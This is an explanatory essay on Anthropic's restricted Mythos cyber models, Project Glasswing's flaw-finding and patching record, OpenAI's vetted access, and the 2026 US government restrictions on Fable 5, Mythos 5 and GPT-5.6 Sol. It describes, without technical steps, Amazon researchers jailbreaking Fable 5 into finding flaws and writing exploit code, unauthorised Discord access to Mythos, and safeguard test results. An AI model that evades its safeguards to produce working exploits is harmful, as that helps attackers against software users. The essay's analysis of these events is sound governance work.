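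Anthropic's announcement described three of the model's discoveries, all of them already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Simon Willison found the OpenBSD patch, dated 25 March, in the project's public list of fixes, surrounded by 27-year-old code. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, also quotes Anthropic's comparison with its previous model, Opus 4.6. Given flaws in the Firefox web browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

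### How Anthropic chose the partners

In April Anthropic said only that the 40 or so unnamed organisations "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". It gave a more specific criterion on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

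The 100 million figure is a loose rule, since it applies only to "most" partners and Anthropic didn't explain how it made the estimates. A company whose code is used in other companies' products can easily claim to affect that many people, while a regional hospital never could, however badly an attack would hurt its patients. Anthropic did not publish a full list of the first group, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out, and ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that it named neither the 150 new organisations nor their countries. The announcement also left out the organisations that had asked and been turned down. Publishing such a list would show thieves where to look for the model, which is a decent reason to keep it private, but without it outsiders can't check whether the criterion explains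 the choices.

Anthropic widened access in stages over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Who could newly use a Mythos model | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 others | 0 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 21 August | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, who got scan results but could not prompt the model | 136 |
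| 6 October | Security professionals who applied and passed Anthropic's checks | 182 |

Mythos Preview strictly has no lead time because it never became generally available. The nearest public release was Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, but Anthropic had made it block security work that could also help an attacker. Security teams outside Project Glasswing therefore waited at least four and a half months for any help from the model with that work.

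### The head-start argument

Anthropic argues that a few chosen defenders should get early access so they can find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Flaws can survive for decades because finding them takes rare skill and a lot of time, and Mythos Preview made the search far easier. Graham expected other developers to have equally good models within 6 to 18 months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards. Attackers could then use those models to search the same code.

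Anthropic restricted the model instead of giving it to every defender because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. In May the company said that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to distinguish the two reliably. So it picked organisations it trusted whose patches would protect the most people. A small bank with no access still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes software the bank uses.

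The weak point is the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Suppose that attackers with a similar model would find A serious flaws, that defenders find a share d of these first, and that they fix a share p of what they find before the attackers arrive. Then:

flaws left for attackers = A × (1 − d × p)

If attackers would find 100 flaws, and defenders find 80 of them and fix half of those, attackers are left with 60. A flaw counts as fixed only once users have installed the patch, because it remains open on every machine that hasn't been updated. The software industry usually waits 90 days before making a flaw public, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. A head start of a few months is short by comparison.

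### What happened to the flaws

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

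The partners reported these totals themselves. Anthropic was more open about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these flaws and confirmed 1,587 (90.6 per cent) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical. The model had therefore rated many real flaws as more serious than they were.

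By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14 per cent. With p at 0.14 in the formula, 86 of the attackers' 100 flaws would still be open even if defenders had found them all, so finding more flaws does little good when so few get fixed.

Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number: most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Later figures, which cover flaws of every severity, suggest that the overload was the lasting problem. The table compares the totals Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's public dashboard in May with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November. The November totals include flaws found by Anthropic's other models.

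| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, the total reported rose by about 21 a day and the total patched by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports even if Anthropic sent no more, while Anthropic's longest estimate of the head start was 18 months.

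However, some of those reports don't need a patch. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without the usual outside check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had about 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves.

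This moved much of the checking to the people Anthropic had said were overloaded. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a huge number of devices. In April he said that he was spending hours a day on AI-written security reports and that many were really good. In November he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were real but of low severity, and the rest were undecided. One project may not be typical, but these results are far below the 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings that Anthropic now counts as "true positives". This is partly because Anthropic's figure includes duplicates, as well as real bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

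Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has kept the most persistent outside count. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and called the results "damning". That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date and the ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. Garrity also misread the ledger's duplicates, about 1,600 flaws that Anthropic had listed twice, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. His broader point still holds, since 629 is a small fraction of 5,087.

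Garrity also traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the worst flaws in time, or that attackers didn't yet have a model that could exploit them. Todd adds in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the rate is roughly normal for flaws of any origin, because attackers have always ignored most flaws.

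The scheme seems to have worked better for companies that own the code they scan. They can assign paid staff to a flaw on the day they find it, as Mozilla apparently did. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic later reported that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. But only some partners answered the survey behind that figure, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched, the number most needed to support the head-start argument.

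Security expert Bruce Schneier found the May data "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's request for trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the company's refusal to release details "a big problem". Anthropic can't publish unpatched flaws without helping attackers. Its ledger partly addresses the objection by listing a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description, for each flaw. Anyone can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written the description by the time the hash was listed. This will prove that Anthropic found the flaws when it said it did, but not that the flaws were important.

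### How long the head start lasted

On 8 April researchers at AISLE, a security company, reported that widely available models could already find some of the flaws Anthropic had described. The Economist's *Examining the Mythos* (2026) reports that Stanislav Fort, a founder of the company, had used several smaller, older models to find the same bug in the operating system FreeBSD. A bug is easier to find once someone else has announced it, but Fort's result still suggests that restricting access to Mythos Preview kept less from attackers than the launch implied. Fort told Axios that the restriction made "more sense" as a way to stop people writing attacks than as a way to stop them finding bugs.

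Tests by UK AISI support that distinction. Mythos Preview did about as well as other models on fairly simple hacking tasks, but noticeably better on one that took dozens of steps. By May it had become the first model to finish both of the institute's simulated attacks.

OpenAI announced its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview, though that doesn't show the two were equally capable. By late June the US government was worried enough about another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to have its release restricted, and Sol reached the public in July. If Sol is about as capable as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's lead over its main competitor was about three months, half of Graham's shortest estimate. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks was closer with her April prediction of "weeks or months".

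The deadline for defenders is the date attackers get such a model without safeguards, which could be much later. In June Anthropic still expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term. Schneier told The Economist that he expected "a mess" in the medium term but an advantage for defenders in the long run, and the other researchers it interviewed agreed about the long run. Companies will eventually be able to check code thoroughly before they publish it, but until then they have decades of old code to repair.

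### Rivals, small banks and the seller's interest

Two of the named partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security software. Their competitors had no public assurance of getting the same tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that success in cybersecurity used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

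The partners' job was to secure their own systems and open-source code, which also helps their competitors' customers. Sharing was limited until 18 May, when Anthropic let partners pass on what they had learned to others who might have the same weaknesses, as Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. The change came 41 days into a head start that may have lasted only three months.

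The commercial stakes rose in August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security companies would build the successor model into products they sell. Their customers would receive a finished result, such as a patch, but couldn't prompt the model, which makes misuse harder. Any security company could register its interest, so the opportunity was no longer limited to firms on the April list, though those firms had four months' more experience with this kind of model. Axios had asked in June whether firms with access would build things that others couldn't match. Nobody has yet shown that they have, and sales figures for the two groups would be better evidence than predictions.

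Small institutions have a different complaint. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named partners. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) reports that the board of an Asian lender called in its chief executive within days to explain how the bank could get access. A small bank benefits from patches to the common software it uses, as Anthropic's argument implies, but no launch partner was likely to scan the bank's own payment system.

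In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier expects Mythos to be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise and use the model's reasoning to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. He therefore wants structured access for academic researchers and specialists in those fields. He seems right about the limits of what a few dozen technology companies can cover. Anthropic's June expansion partly addressed this by adding power, water and healthcare organisations, although these were still mostly large suppliers.

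Access alone would not have solved the small institutions' problem. The Economist reports that Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 on tokens to find one of the flaws, which is a lot for a volunteer project. Much of the code in home routers, televisions and factory machines has no maintainer to write a patch. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access from the start, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. Credits pay for searching and for drafting patches, but they are less useful to a maintainer who has no time to read the results.

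The Economist lists three ways a developer itself gains from restricting access to a model. Competitors can't train their own models on its answers, which makes it harder to copy. A developer short of computing power can admit customers only when it has room for them. And independent products such as Cursor, which let customers switch between models, can't offer the restricted one, so some customers may move to the developer's own tools. The article also calls exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool", as the example of the Asian lender's board shows.

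None of this shows that the danger was invented. Willison, who was not a partner and had no access to the model himself, acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. But he thought the caution was justified and the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". UK AISI's tests and the Firefox fixes also support Anthropic's account of what the model could do. The $100 million in credits is weaker evidence of good faith, because Anthropic set the price of the tokens and presumably provides them for less. Still, the commercial gains meant Anthropic had little reason to hurry, and the people waiting could not tell whether weak safeguards or a shortage of computers was causing the delay.

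Some critics object to the arrangement regardless of which partners are chosen. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argue that a company's internal judgement should not be the only control on a technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that limits on access concentrate control over AI, whether a company or a government imposes them. The two criticisms are hard to satisfy together, since the most obvious outside check on a company is a government. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such projects, but in June the company was still choosing the partners itself.

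### The missing agency and the uninvited users

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US civilian agency that helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. Two weeks after the launch, it had no access to Mythos Preview, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using the model even though the department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CAISI was reportedly testing it.

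It isn't clear who decided that CISA would not have access to the model. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's abilities, and both declined to comment on the report. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration, which had also proposed large cuts to its budget, so it may have been slow to ask for access. Because CISA does not write the software that most companies run, its absence probably left few flaws unfound. The harm was to its advice, because security teams at utilities and banks often rely on CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, and it had to answer questions about a model it had only heard described.

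CISA got full access in June, about two months after the first partners. An official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) that the White House had still not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model.

People Anthropic had not invited also used Mythos Preview. Members of a group on Discord, an online chat service, told Bloomberg that they had gained access on 7 April, the day the model was announced. According to Tech Brew's summary, they had access for weeks. The group said it had used the model to build simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

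The incident seems to have done little harm, but it is a problem for the head-start argument, which assumes that only defenders have the model. A more hostile group would not have told a journalist. Giving more defenders access, as many critics want, would also make the restriction harder to enforce. Anthropic now requires even the least privileged members of its security programme to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their access keys at least every seven days.

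### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. The launch followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits. In April, Axios' *Scoop* on OpenAI's plans described the programme as invitation-only for organisations that wanted its more capable or permissive models. It soon expanded into a system in which OpenAI vets researchers and organisations that want to do security work and decides which may use a version with fewer refusals.

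Anthropic also kept a whole model from the public, while OpenAI restricted only GPT-5.4-Cyber, a tailored version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI had put GPT-5.4 itself on sale in March, so a firm that failed the checks could still use it for everything its safeguards allowed. Being left out of Trusted Access was therefore less of a disadvantage than being left out of Glasswing. OpenAI's approach also relied more on those safeguards, because anyone who got round them would have much of what the vetted users had.

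Anthropic has since moved towards vetting. On 6 October it merged Project Glasswing with its existing Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out who qualifies for each:

- Defense Access is for security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days.
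- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. They must show evidence such as professional certificates or past reports, and reviews take two weeks or more.
- Specialized Access is for teams that test the most critical systems, such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Glasswing's existing members moved to this level.

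Anthropic tested the levels on a set of simulated attacks. The public version refused the first request every time, and the Defense Access version blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team version blocked none and completed 34, the same number as the model with no safeguards. Preventing misuse of the Red Team version therefore depends almost entirely on choosing the right people to use it.

Published criteria address some of the complaints about Glasswing. A municipal water company no longer has to affect 100 million people to qualify, and a firm that Anthropic rejects can see what evidence it lacked and apply again after seven days. The vetting still favors established companies, which can produce certificates and annual reports more easily than new ones. For instance, a small testing firm without the usual accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. Anthropic may also narrow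 or withdraw anyone's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

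## June 2026: the US government limits who may use Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic itself chose the first organisations to use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI vetted its own security customers, but in June 2026 the US government intervened. It ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. It also got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers.

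### CAISI's testing agreements

Until then, the government had mostly used early access for testing. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models.

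Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Experts from across the government can take part, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings. The announcement describes collaboration on testing and research but doesn't mention any power to delay a release or choose a developer's customers.

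### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the public can't see the tests or the threshold.

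Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although O'Brien and other reporters described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If the government took 30 days and the partners had the model for another 30, the public would wait 60 days, which is a whole release cycle for a developer that releases a model every two months.

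The order also addresses some of the problems Project Glasswing ran into. It directs the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Developers, however, do not have to supply community banks with anything. The Treasury must set up a clearing house with industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed.

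The section on frontier models ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. If a developer releases a model every 60 days, 14 days is 23 per cent of its release cycle and 90 days is one and a half cycles, so a developer that waited 90 days would often have its next model ready before the government finished with the current one. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

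The signed text shortened the window but changed little else. An editor's note in Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes it as "nearly identical" to a leaked draft. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" and said that people still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

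### Anthropic takes two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had already tested those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

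Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a narrower way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report. The administration says Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

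At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed a licence before it could give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

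Lutnick gave no reason. Anthropic said officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and it had to work out which report they were relying on. This reversed the usual situation, in which governments depend on developers to tell them what a model can do.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic gave its fullest defence on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its filters block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws. They also block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, in case they misjudge a more dangerous one. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says Amazon's method got only requests within the margin past the filters, and allowed routine defensive work.

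Anthropic then tried the same work with other models. It reports that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and Facebook's former security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models pose. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

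This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing unusually dangerous out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence that nobody could have taken the method further. Officials may have been worried that someone could. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it's hard to see why the government had to act within hours, unless it had evidence it has not published.

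The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. Developers have an interest in which scoring method the government accepts, and Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

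### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. He used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have used such letters to stop sales to specific buyers who might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Just Security calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it applied to any foreign national anywhere.

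*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the legal basis doubtful. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but his letter covered people from every foreign country. It also isn't clear that getting an answer from a model counts as receiving an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but a Fable user never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department has treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside these rules.

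The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. The essay's answer is that skilled engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. That seems a good answer for ordinary customers. It would not help foreign employees who work directly with Fable's weights, since giving them the weights probably does count as releasing the technology.

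A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the restrictions ended. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order against Anthropic and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the general public, stayed offline. This order makes sense if officials cared most about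 knowing who the users were, since nobody could check the identity of everyone who might use Fable 5.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. It had been on sale for three days and then unavailable for nearly three weeks. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for these and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

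Anthropic also promised designated officials more early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The officials would get the safeguards to test too, along with computing power and help from Anthropic's engineers.

Some of those who had lost access to Mythos 5 did not regain it when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, some abroad. On 9 July, Quartz reported that only a narrow set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.

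### OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the first group to be so small. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology requested the restrictions. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

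Sam Altman told his staff about the plan on 24 June and spoke to Lutnick the same day. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. On 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected users, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. OpenAI expected to add more customers the following week, including some in other countries.

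CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release the model on 9 July. Companies that first got GPT-5.6 through the preview therefore had a 13-day lead. Some testers, such as Pietro Schirano, had started months earlier.

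The release followed roughly the sequence in the 2 June order, though the framework didn't yet exist and no model could officially be "covered". The government had access to GPT-5.6 for about a month, then a small group of partners got it, and then the public did. The order provides for the government to help choose partners, although Quartz wrote that the arrangement went beyond the voluntary framework because the government curated the list of customers. The bigger difference is that OpenAI had not wanted a partner stage at all.

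It's hard to tell how much safer the delay made the model. OpenAI says it worked with partners and expert organisations during the preview to test and strengthen the safeguards, and Altman told CNBC that officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, does not identify any change that officials asked for. It mentions about 700,000 hours of chip time spent on automated attacks against the safeguards, but OpenAI had given almost the same figure on the first day of the preview, so it had probably done most of that work by then.

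### Whether the government approved each customer

OpenAI and the White House have described the government's role quite differently. Altman described it most directly in a memo to staff, which The Information quoted. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was more guarded. Its executives gave reporters a little more detail, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. A White House official then disputed, in a statement to Axios, that permission was involved at all.

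| Date | Speaker | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Altman, to staff | The government was "approving access customer by customer" |
| 26 June | OpenAI, in public | The partners' participation "has been shared with the government" |
| 26 June | OpenAI executives, to reporters | OpenAI sends the government a list and gets feedback |
| 7 or 8 July | White House official | "No such permission is required or granted" |

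Most news reports used the word "approved", but they don't independently confirm it. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* points out that much of the detail came from Altman's account to staff and from unnamed sources, and little from the government.

Altman's memo is probably the best evidence, because he had dealt with the officials himself and was explaining the procedure to the people who would have to follow it. He also had some reason to exaggerate, since that let him blame the government for a disappointing launch. OpenAI's public wording doesn't contradict him. If a company would drop any customer that officials objected to, then sending them a list of customers and waiting for their comments is asking for approval.

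The White House official, responding to the report of a "green light" for general release, said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This describes who has the legal right to decide, but leaves open what officials did with OpenAI's list. Most likely, they reviewed the names and OpenAI behaved as though it needed their agreement, without any formal legal approval. If officials had rejected a customer OpenAI proposed, that would be much stronger evidence of a veto, but these accounts include no such case.

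It is clearer who decided which companies could use Mythos 5, because Lutnick attached a list to a signed letter. OpenAI didn't name its 20 GPT-5.6 customers, and its executives said they couldn't share how the White House was judging them. A company without access couldn't tell whether OpenAI had left it out or an official had removed it.

### The case for the restrictions

Officials mainly argued that these models were unusually good at hacking. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI's figures support the comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, Sol scored 73.5 per cent with reduced safeguards. Mythos Preview scored 74.2, Mythos 5 scored 78 and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 47.9.

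Anthropic had decided in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release generally, so it was reasonable for officials to want time with a model that scored almost the same. Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for alarming Washington by describing Mythos as something like a cyber weapon, but admitted there was "some truth to it".

OpenAI answered that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That limitation is a fair reason to release a model cautiously.

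Some officials made much bigger claims. On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department cleared Fable 5 to go back on sale worldwide the same day.

The restrictions on GPT-5.6 make more sense as time for testing than as a head start for defenders. A 13-day preview left little time to patch vulnerabilities. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI or the government picked the 20 companies for their role in protecting other people's systems.

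### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, "cyber defenders, and global partners". It accepted the preview as the quickest route to a general release. Security teams outside the group of 20 had to wait for a better model while attackers could keep using other ones. But the wait was less than two weeks, far shorter than most organisations had already waited for anything like Mythos Preview.

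OpenAI also had reasons to keep its objections mild. The Next Web suggests that government involvement made it harder for critics to blame the company alone if something went wrong. OpenAI was also in talks with the administration about the government taking a stake in the company. Altman later sounded more sympathetic to the process. He told CNBC that a company that wants to release a powerful model widely needs to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

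### Whether this amounts to licensing

Several critics say the government now effectively licenses AI models. In Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school describes "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls it an "informal" one with no consistent rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes Trump, but Ball's criticism suggests the worry isn't purely partisan.

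The wording of the order's licensing clause doesn't support the center's claim that the directive against Anthropic is "a stark contradiction" of it. The clause prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. It doesn't prohibit licensing under other laws, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick relied on export law, so he could impose a licence requirement ten days after the order without breaching its text. If the White House official said that the order "bars" mandatory licensing, as Axios paraphrased it, the official was wrong for the same reason.

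In his letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" and threatened penalties if it didn't, so "in all but name" is too weak in Anthropic's case, at least for foreign users. Whether he had the legal power to do so is a separate question. The requirement differed from the usual idea of a licensing system because it covered two models from one company and came after they had gone on sale.

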